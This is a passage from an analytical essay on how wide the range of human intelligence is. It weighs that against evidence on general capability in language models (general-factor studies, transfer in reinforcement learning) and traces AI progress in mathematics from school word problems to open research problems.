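Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* reports a similar gap among developers who all had to reach an acceptable standard of quality. The top half were on average 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half, and about 30% of the variation came from differences in the same person's results across tasks. The gap may be wider in ordinary work. At one company that Jørgensen cites, a quarter of almost 200 programmers completed 77% of the tasks over twelve years, though not all the programmers worked on the software full time.

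Hard examinations produce much wider gaps. In December 2025, 4,335 undergraduates sat the Putnam mathematics competition. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), the top score was 110 out of 120 and the median was 2, a ratio of 55 to 1 among people who had chosen to enter a mathematics contest. The ratio is this large because the problems are so hard that most entrants score close to zero. Adding 50 points' worth of questions that every entrant could answer would reduce it to about 3 to 1 without changing anyone's mathematical ability.

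David Wechsler, a psychologist who later designed widely used IQ tests, collected evidence that people differ much less than this. For his book *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he examined about ninety sets of measurements, from pulse rate to card sorting. To exclude extreme cases, he ranked each thousand people, dropped the first and the last, and divided the 999th person's figure by the 2nd person's. William Stephenson's 1936 review of the book lists some of the results.

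| Measure | 999th person's figure divided by 2nd person's |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| A hard learning task | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ less than they usually believe. He thought that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a superior person, but that this advantage leads to vastly greater output. Shockley's hurdles show one way that could happen.

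### Why the answer depends on the unit

Stephenson admired the book but was certain that Wechsler could have found very different facts if he had looked elsewhere. University College London gave some 400 students a year an intelligence test as part of its entrance examination. By Wechsler's own method, the scores ranged from 50 to 400, a ratio of 8. Each question had a time limit, and slow candidates rarely finished a question. Stephenson pointed out that a longer test with more questions would further widen the gap between the brilliant and the slow.

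Ratios only make sense on a scale that has both a true zero and equal steps, as weight does and IQ does not. Test publishers now convert raw results into a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, as a commenter noted on tickybob (2025), *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* On that scale, Wechsler's 2nd and 999th persons would score about 56 and 144, a ratio of 2.6. If publishers had set the average at 500, the same two people would score about 456 and 544, a ratio of 1.2.

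Other units have different problems. Ranks show who is ahead but not by how much. For example, half of the Putnam entrants, more than two thousand people, scored between 0 and 2 points. Elo ratings express odds of winning, which exist only for contests, and adding luck to a game would bring the same players' odds closer to even. The most relevant measure for the narrow-range claim is development effort, or how hard it is to build a machine that performs at a given level. AI Impacts was also most interested in this measure, but had no formal unit for it.

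tickybob tried to express the human range in computing power. The number of neurons in the human cortex has a standard deviation of up to 17%, and brain volume accounts for perhaps 5% of the variation in intelligence test scores. For neurons to account for all of it, their spread would have to be √(1/0.05) = 4.47 times as large, or 76%. The cleverest of ten billion people would be about 6.5 standard deviations above the average and would have the equivalent of 1 + 0.76 × 6.5 = 5.9 times the average number of neurons. A language model six times as large needs about 36 times as much computing power to train, which is slightly less than the step from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. tickybob called this a toy model, and it fails for people below the average. Anyone more than 1.3 standard deviations down, almost a tenth of humanity, would have fewer than zero neurons.

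No better unit covers everything from mice to machines. Elo can't rate mice, because they can't play chess. Biologists use the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size, and Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex gives it as 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against a factor of three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (five units against two).

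Comparing what species have achieved isn't a reliable way to measure their intelligence either. *How Smart Are Humans?* speculates that language, which lets people exchange complex ideas and pass knowledge down the generations, may account for most of the human lead. If so, people could be only one and a half times as intelligent as other primates and still be the only ones to reach space.

### What harmful mutations can explain

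Grace's rocket cars with broken fuel tanks stand for people who carry harmful mutations. According to *The evolution of personality disorders*, each person inherits about 70 new mutations, which are far more likely to be harmful or neutral than useful. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* explains that mutations have many ways to affect intelligence, because damage at any of a great many places in the genome can do so.

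The balance between new mutations and natural selection depends on how often mutations arise, how strongly selection favors intelligence and how much harm the average mutation does, not on how hard it is to improve a healthy brain. AI Impacts argues that although breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it. Similarly, runners' bodies have nearly the same design, yet the fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

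Genetic research supports part of this account. In *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* (2018), Hill, Arslan and colleagues studied about 20,000 people in Scotland, many of them related. Relatives share long stretches of DNA, so comparing them can reveal the effects of rare variants that standard tests on unrelated people miss. Over half of the genetic variation in intelligence came from variants that those tests capture poorly, which is consistent with selection keeping harmful variants rare.

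More direct evidence comes from variants that damage known genes. In *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) found that British children who carried more of these variants tended to have lower IQs. The link was stronger among low scorers and weakened as the children grew up. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) found a similar link in 76,783 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study.

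However, damage of this kind accounts for little of the overall spread. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of genes explain 1% of the variation in adult cognitive performance. Common variants matter too. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* reports that researchers have linked them to cognition at nearly 4,000 places in the genome, each with a small effect. The larger share that Hill and colleagues found also includes rare variants outside the coding parts and bigger rearrangements of DNA, so the results need not conflict. But they don't establish that broken parts account for most of the difference between an average person and Einstein.

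Grace's argument requires only a fair probability that mutations alone would make people differ widely. Other findings would be better evidence of how hard it is to improve intelligence. For instance, if people became much smarter by using more energy for thinking, that would suggest that making machines larger would make them much smarter too. Grace's argument removes one reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it isn't a reason to expect a slow crossing.

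### Alexander's four explanations

Alexander found Grace's record of slow crossings convincing, but he still found it obvious that an average person and Einstein are close together compared with their distance from a mouse. In a 2017 essay on Slate Star Codex, he tried four ways of reconciling the two, beginning with Grace's explanation based on mutations. He usually likes such explanations but thought this one left too much out. Mutations can explain why people differ, but the distance from a mouse to an average person still seems immeasurably greater than the distance from that person to Einstein.

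Perhaps brains are not built for chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator for homework, so she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it does only a few operations a second, no matter how fast the computer is. Similarly, a brain can work out the path of a ball in milliseconds, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Weak chess players may be relying on a slow, improvised method like the girl's calculator, while masters, who report simply seeing patterns on the board, may have found a way to use much more of the brain's computing power. If so, people with very similar brains could differ enormously at chess.

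Alexander's counterexample was driving, which uses abilities that brains certainly evolved for, such as recognizing objects and moving around them. In 2017, self-driving cars seemed to him to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best. One person's impression of one technology is weak evidence, and the explanation may still be right about chess.

Another possibility is that a machine is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so its average may stay within the human range for years without the machine ever resembling a mediocre human. Self-driving cars, for example, already had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or with animals running onto the road. Alexander thought this explanation was true but was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often. The selection effect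 in contests between people and machines partly explains this, because nobody stages a contest when the machine's average is far outside that range.

The last explanation is that the human range really is vast. Alexander proposes a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that reaches the chimp's score in five years and keeps gaining four points a year will need another 45 years to reach Einstein's. A year earlier, in his *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander had used almost the same numbers for the scale he rejected.

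To test the idea, he compared brain sizes. The brains in a sample of 46 men ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, while chimp brains range from 275 to 500. He judged the range among the men to be about as large as the gap between the smallest of their brains and a chimp's, though it is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimeters compared with at least 550. But he noted that most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without shrinking it, so size probably understates how much people differ. His only objection to a vast human range was a feeling that it "can't possibly be true".

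If the human range is vast, AI improving at a steady rate would take a long time to cross it in areas such as common sense and political judgment, which would be good news. But a vast range would also mean that evolution had raised intelligence enormously in a short time, so intelligence might be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compared this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made bigger by adding hydrogen. He admitted that the comparison did not fit the AI of 2017, when every better chess engine took a lot of work. It fits later language models better, since they improved with more computing power and data.

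### Talent and practice

Commenting on Alexander's essay, a reader called cnq7 compared an average adult with a newborn on Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The adult does far better, although cnq7 thought the newborn's brain was at least as good as hardware. The adult has learned to group visual input into edges and edges into shapes. cnq7 thought Einstein's lead over an average person similarly came from a few more layers of learned grouping. The comparison is imperfect because a newborn's brain is still growing, but it shows how much of a gap in performance can come from learning.

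Genes also contribute to differences in ability. Malawsky and colleagues cite twin studies in which the heritability of cognitive ability rises from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.6 in adulthood. Heritability is the share of the variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It doesn't measure how much practice could improve everyone's ability. If all the pupils in a school had the same chess lessons, talent might explain most of the differences between them, even if the lessons had made them all far better than any untrained player.

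The programming experiments are a better guide than chess to how much talent differs, because a chess champion has also practiced far more than a beginner. Most of the people in Prechelt's larger collection were computer science students with similar educations. The twofold gap between their faster and slower halves is much smaller than the gaps in chess or the Putnam competition. Prechelt suggested that the gaps might have been larger in the 1960s because programmers' training varied more then. Jørgensen's data suggest that the differences between developers stay about constant as they gain experience, so practice doesn't seem to even them out.

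A machine, however, has to match everything a champion can do, including what the champion learned. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that human brains differ little in design and still be wrong that AI will cross the human range quickly. How long that takes depends on how AI acquires the knowledge that champions learn. For decades, chess programmers coded much of that knowledge by hand, whereas AlphaZero acquired its own in hours by playing against itself.

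## GPT-3 and GPT-4 as general systems

AlphaZero could play only board games. The generality claim got its first strong support outside games in May 2020, when OpenAI presented a language model called GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which was ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. These parameters stayed fixed after pretraining. A user stated a task in ordinary text, usually with a few worked examples, and GPT-3 continued the text. For a translation, a user could type three French words with their English equivalents, then a fourth French word, and let the model supply the English.

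Until then, the best results on language tasks had usually come from models that developers retrained for each task. GPT-3 sometimes came close to those models using only the examples in its prompt. People also found it hard to tell its news articles from human-written ones. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests, and Brown and colleagues warned that its results on others were hard to interpret because its training data, which came largely from the web, may have included the test questions.

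OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's scores on a range of professional and school exams written for humans, for which OpenAI had done no special training. If some of an exam's questions had appeared in the training data, OpenAI also ran the exam without them and reported the lower score. On the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, around the 10th percentile of test-takers. GPT-4 scored 298, around the 90th percentile, so a gain of 85 points was enough to overtake about four-fifths of test-takers.

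The people in this comparison had all studied law, so it leaves out much of the human range, even though the result resembles the quick passage from village idiot to Einstein. The 90th percentile was also too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test-takers. Among qualified attorneys, it placed at the 45th percentile overall and the 15th on the written parts.

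GPT-4 made a similar but uneven jump on Polish medical exams. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) covers exams that doctors and dentists take to qualify as specialists. Each exam has 120 questions with five possible answers, and the pass mark is 60%. GPT-3.5 passed none of the 297 exams. One version of GPT-4 passed 184, and a later one passed 222. The earlier version failed every exam in orthodontics, pediatric dentistry and several other dental specialties, although it had learned dentistry the same way as the rest of medicine.

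By 2026 developers were offering single models for far more than exams. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 that June, it listed software engineering, office knowledge work, vision and scientific work among the model's strengths, ProPakistani reported. Language models could also passably play games that nobody had trained them to play. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Craftax, a survival game with nine floors to explore, where the player gathers resources and prepares for later dangers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4% of the maximum reward in the one game it played. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 15.8% under the same conditions. Both models were helped by software that kept a record of plans and landmarks and gave advice for each floor.

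### One learner or many services

Yudkowsky had expected general ability to come from a single well-designed learner, while Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford expected it to come from a large collection of specialized systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected that writers on very capable AI usually imagine a mind that rationally pursues goals, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. He started instead from the fact that AI systems are products of research and development that perform tasks for people.

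In the slides of *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that AI can automate research and development because it automates tasks, and research and development consists of tasks. Automated research then improves the technology behind it, and the result is a service for every task that people want done. "Automated service development is general intelligence," Drexler wrote. The collection of services is general because it is comprehensive and can add whatever is missing, and no single service needs to be good at everything. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for a specific task, with limited time and resources, and that may be superintelligent at that task alone. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference series, Drexler described AI agents that act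 on their own as useful products of this technology but not central to it.

If Drexler was right, the generality claim is false for individual systems. In his view, each field gets good AI when a person or machine develops a service for it, so there is no particular reason to expect a system built for law to be good at physics.

GPT-3 appeared sixteen months after those slides and fits Yudkowsky's expectation better. The same parameters handle law, medicine and programming, and a user can often get a new service by writing just a paragraph of instructions. Drexler had not expected one pretrained model to do so much of the work of developing services.

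Other features of today's AI look more like services. Most requests to a language model are bounded tasks that end with an answer. Developers also combine calls to a model into larger systems. In the Craftax test, for example, one call chose the next move while separate calls updated the record of plans. Some specialized models are still used, such as the one that suggests edits in the programming tool Cursor. AI companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which suggests that one general ability is not enough.

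### The general factor

Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarize this tendency with a *general factor*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers now apply the same method to AI, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. A table of invented scores, in percent, illustrates the method.

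| | Mathematics | Law | Office research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (2020) | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Model B (2022) | 30 | 45 | 10 |
| Model C (2024) | 65 | 65 | 20 |
| Model D (2026) | 95 | 80 | 30 |
| Model E (2026) | 80 | 95 | 40 |
| Skilled employee | 50 | 70 | 85 |

The calculation uses only the five models. It puts the tests on a common scale, by subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing by the standard deviation, and then correlates each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Mathematics and law correlate at 0.94, mathematics and office research at 0.90, and law and office research at 0.98.

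The last step is to find the weighted sum of the three rescaled scores that differs most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. If all the weights are positive, a model with a high value tends to be better at everything, and researchers treat the component as a general factor. When K tests all correlate with each other at about r, the component's share of the total variation is roughly

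(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For three tests with an average correlation of 0.94, that comes to 96%.

The figures for real models are lower but still high. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They used twelve tests of reading, arithmetic, common sense and subject knowledge. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. They found the factor using factor analysis, a related method that separates the variation the tests share from the variation specific to each test. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on the factor, with a correlation of 0.54.

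The factor might be stronger in models than in people for mundane reasons. People get tired and have bad days, whereas a model can answer thousands of questions, so its scores contain less noise. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure. Their tests also covered a narrower range than a full human test battery, with nothing on spatial reasoning. For that reason they avoided the term "general intelligence", and they left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or acquired knowledge.

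*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied models straight after pretraining, from 21 families of similarly built models of different sizes. Within a family, the first principal component of the benchmark scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Developers who scale up a model should therefore expect nearly all its scores to improve together, even if they aren't targeting a particular subject. A second, much smaller component emphasized mathematics and programming.

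Later studies of newer models found the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis of ten widely used benchmarks. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined benchmarks created since 2023 and found a weaker but still dominant factor.

| | Who or what took the tests | Tests | Share of variation in the first factor |
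|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | About 50% |
| Human test batteries, according to Ilić and Gignac | People | Various | 40–50% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the researchers used different methods and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores.

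Epoch AI also publishes a single number for each model's general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They give each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assume that the model's score will be

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Elo formula for chess, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. A computer then fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the known scores, which in the original paper were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable capability estimates if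 other models' results link their tests.

The index now combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI fixed its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 stayed at the top longer than any other model, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026).

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully capture what a model can do. On a programming benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted, and some of Google's Gemini models did worse. On a benchmark that involves images, the pattern was reversed. Epoch AI's principal component analysis showed the same thing. Models scored high on its second component, which was barely distinguishable from noise, if they were good at long tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognized this as a description of Claude, so the component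 was named "Claudiness". By May 2026 Claude's weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) puts the mathematics scores of two recent Claude models within a point of their general scores.

### Why a strong factor does not make a model even

In the invented table, the general factor accounts for 96% of the variation, yet every model from 2024 on is badly uneven by human standards. Model D scores 95 in mathematics, where the skilled employee scores 50, and 30 in office research, where the employee scores 85. The factor doesn't reflect this unevenness because its calculation first subtracts each test's average. Adding 50 points to every model's office research score would put Model E above the employee without changing any correlations.

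A general factor is therefore evidence that a model that beats others in one field will probably beat them in most. People often take the generality claim to mean also that an AI at expert level in one field will be at about that level in others. Testing that requires human scores on the same tasks. The Epoch index doesn't compare models with people either, because it measures how hard a task is for AI models on average, which may differ greatly from how hard it is for people.

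The size of the factor also depends on which models are in the sample. In the table, the correlations are high mainly because the models span six years in which all scores rose. Models D and E came out in the same year, and which of them is better depends on the test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes the same point about real models, which went from being bad at everything to being good at everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between those in different fields, and warned that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures. For example, almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above GPT-2.

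Krakauer divided the models by period to reduce this effect. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for only 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Specialization would explain the fall, but the later group had only four models, and with so few, the first component must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are.

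*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a larger sample and corrected for release dates directly. The sample was 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting), all scored on the same twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitated paid professional work or tasks that require using software tools. Release date alone explained half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date from every score cut the factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, so the general trend over time doesn't account for the whole factor. The four work and tool-use benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

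But when Zhu predicted models' scores on one benchmark from their scores on the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than one with the statistical methods that fitted best, though one factor did better with another type of method. Some abilities may also be missing from the usual benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, models' scores on a picture version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. That result comes from at most ten models, so it is weak evidence at best.

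### Whether training in one field improves others

To find out whether getting better at mathematics makes a model better at law, researchers can train a model in one field and test it in others. Correlations can't settle the question, because developers usually improve many things at once. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the stage of training that has contributed most to progress in mathematics and code.

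Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used different methods to train copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, and another by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
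|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics and science. But the copy that imitated solutions became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while the copy that learned by reinforcement improved on all four tests. Imitation changed the model's internal workings more than reinforcement did, including the parts it used for unrelated tasks. So whether skill in mathematics carries over to other tasks depends partly on how the model learned it.

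Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Breaking Barriers*, which compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the fields the training had covered and fell by 3.19% elsewhere. The researchers then trained three copies of a small model, one each on mathematics, code and knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on mathematics or code improved results in the other, but not in law, finance or medicine. Training on the knowledge-heavy subjects helped with both mathematics and code.

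The models' different starting points probably explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues excluded models that had only been pretrained, and the small model they trained had already learned step-by-step reasoning from a larger one. Huan and colleagues started from a freshly pretrained model, which could still gain that general habit. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also started from a pretrained model and saw large gains outside the training field. After reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems, almost none of which involved programming, their main model's score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Most gains of this kind came within the first 1,000 training problems, which is very little for learning a new subject but could be enough for the model to make better use of what it already knew.

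Training on mathematics also made the model better at conversation, but far less than training on conversations did. On one test, a judge compared the model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's. Training on mathematics raised its win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on conversations, with rewards from a model trained on human preferences, raised it to 61.2%. Training on conversations also improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems. So training on conversations can also produce general gains, and the usual training on mathematics and code leaves out qualities that can't be rewarded by simply checking the answer.

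Transfer between fields is also lopsided. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on mathematics helped in all three other fields tested, but training in those fields did little for mathematics or made it worse. Writing database queries was the most isolated skill. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), which trained models to pick the best of several answers, practice on mathematics helped them choose between programs, but practice on programs barely helped them choose between mathematical answers. One suggested reason is that a faulty program can pass a short list of tests, so rewards for code are less reliable. However, *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made programming worse.

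Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 simple games drawn in text characters, then gave it reasoning puzzles from a separate collection. It solved 63.48% of them, more than copies of the model trained on mathematics or code. This is stronger evidence for general learning than transfer from mathematics to programming, although puzzles and games have much in common.

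Nearly all these experiments used models far smaller than GPT-3, let alone the leading models of 2026. Companies train the leading models on many fields at once and rarely publish experiments that would separate the effects of training on each field.

### A general method or broad data

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want them all. The deep world is close to what Yudkowsky expected, while the contingent world is close to Hanson's view of intelligence as many good modules, except that one model now contains them all.

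Both sides can point to the history of language models. In favor of a general method, GPT-3 learned many tasks from plain text that nobody had selected for those tasks, and in Yin and colleagues' experiment, mathematics problems made a model better at programming. But the text already contained examples of an enormous number of tasks. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their scores might rise together because they share data, regardless of how much the method contributes.

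The experiments on transfer are compatible with this explanation. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other fields helped most in mathematics, code and science, all of which pretraining had covered well. In fields that pretraining had covered less, performance was hard to improve without training in the field itself. This suggests that reinforcement learning largely draws out abilities that a model already has. If so, training on mathematics problems can improve a model's programming only because its pretraining included a great deal of code.

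Epoch AI took Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The models later improved at mathematics, but outsiders can't tell whether this came from general progress or from extra work on mathematics. Companies' spending on training tasks for particular industries is better evidence for the contingent world, though they might buy such tasks even if the benefits spread widely.

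The two explanations are partly compatible, since pretraining is a general method that still needs text about each subject. They differ over fields with little data. If the method is what matters, a better model should improve even at tasks unlike anything in its training. Epoch AI suggests testing this with a new benchmark for an unusual skill and checking whether scores on it correlate with general ability. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model. Researchers are also more likely to notice a new benchmark if the best models fail it, which would make separate abilities look more common than they are.

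If models' abilities depend on breadth of data, they can still become good at nearly everything, but someone has to pay for progress in each field. AI would then cross the human range at different times in different fields, soonest where data and reliable checks are cheap.

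## Mathematics from school problems to open problems

Of the fields that people train in for years, mathematics is where AI has come closest to the old prediction. Models can learn from a vast written record, and programs can check much of the work with little computation. In 2021 the best language models did slightly worse than schoolchildren on arithmetic word problems. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis.

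### From word problems to Olympiad gold

In October 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one of them, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. In OpenAI's best system, one model wrote a hundred solutions to each problem and a second model chose the most promising one. On a sample of the problems the system scored 55%, and a small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. A copy of GPT-3 trained on similar problems solved about a third.

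MATH, a harder benchmark from the same year, used problems from high-school competitions. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues built it and also tested a few people on it. A computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best language model they tested scored 6.9%. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in September 2024.

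Models that did well on competition problems could still fail at arithmetic. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) recalls that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers in September 2023, more than a year after Minerva had overtaken the doctoral student.

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best high-school students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three difficult competition problems, Scientific American reports. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The problems came from that year's Olympiad, but AlphaProof worked under easier conditions than the students did. People first translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of them.

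In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, which about 11% of the students won. This time the models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. By early 2026 basically every leading model had reached gold, Litt said in an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*.

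### The bet on Olympiad gold

Yudkowsky had forecast this result better than Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of his main critics. The two debated the pace of AI progress in late 2021, when Christiano expected smoother growth, and they looked for a question on which their forecasts differed. They chose whether an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Yudkowsky won the bet and later cited it when critics attacked his scale of intelligence.

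Both men thought that gold by 2025 was unlikely, so the result is only moderate evidence for Yudkowsky's view. If the forecasts were exactly 8% and 16%, someone who trusted both men equally beforehand should favor Yudkowsky by two to one after the gold medals. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favored Christiano by only 92 to 84. Christiano had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve an Olympiad's hardest problem. The gold-medal systems missed only one problem in 2025, the sixth, which is usually the hardest.

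The bet was about how soon AI would reach a certain level, so it can't show whether progress was smooth or sudden. Scores on MATH rose over three and a half years, which fits Christiano's picture of steady growth, though at a faster pace than he expected. Winning gold also didn't require a machine that improves itself or is good at everything.

### Into open problems

Olympiad organizers already know the answers to their problems, so comparing AI with research mathematicians requires problems that nobody has solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of these, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public list of them. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 problems on the list were reclassified from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those solutions were years old and had only just come to light. Dahlgren (2026), in *AI for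 mathematics*, reports that by late March 2026 AI tools had helped to solve around 50 of Erdős's problems, a few of them largely without human help.

A more controlled test followed in June, when thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten problems for a project called First Proof. Carolyn Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that answers to seven of the ten problems received a passing grade. That total combines the work of four AI systems, so any single system may have solved fewer.

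In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems by an early version of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding them took about $2,000 of computing at the prices of OpenAI's existing model. A commenter on Understanding AI cites an OpenAI researcher who mentioned the model's failed attempts on the Millennium problems, seven famous questions (one since solved) that each carry a million-dollar prize. The commenter guessed that the model had solved between 1% and 5% of the problems OpenAI gave it.

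OpenAI released Astra publicly in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8%. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard math problems with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest, research-level part. When the benchmark first appeared in November 2024, before Tier 4 was added, leading models solved under 2% of it.

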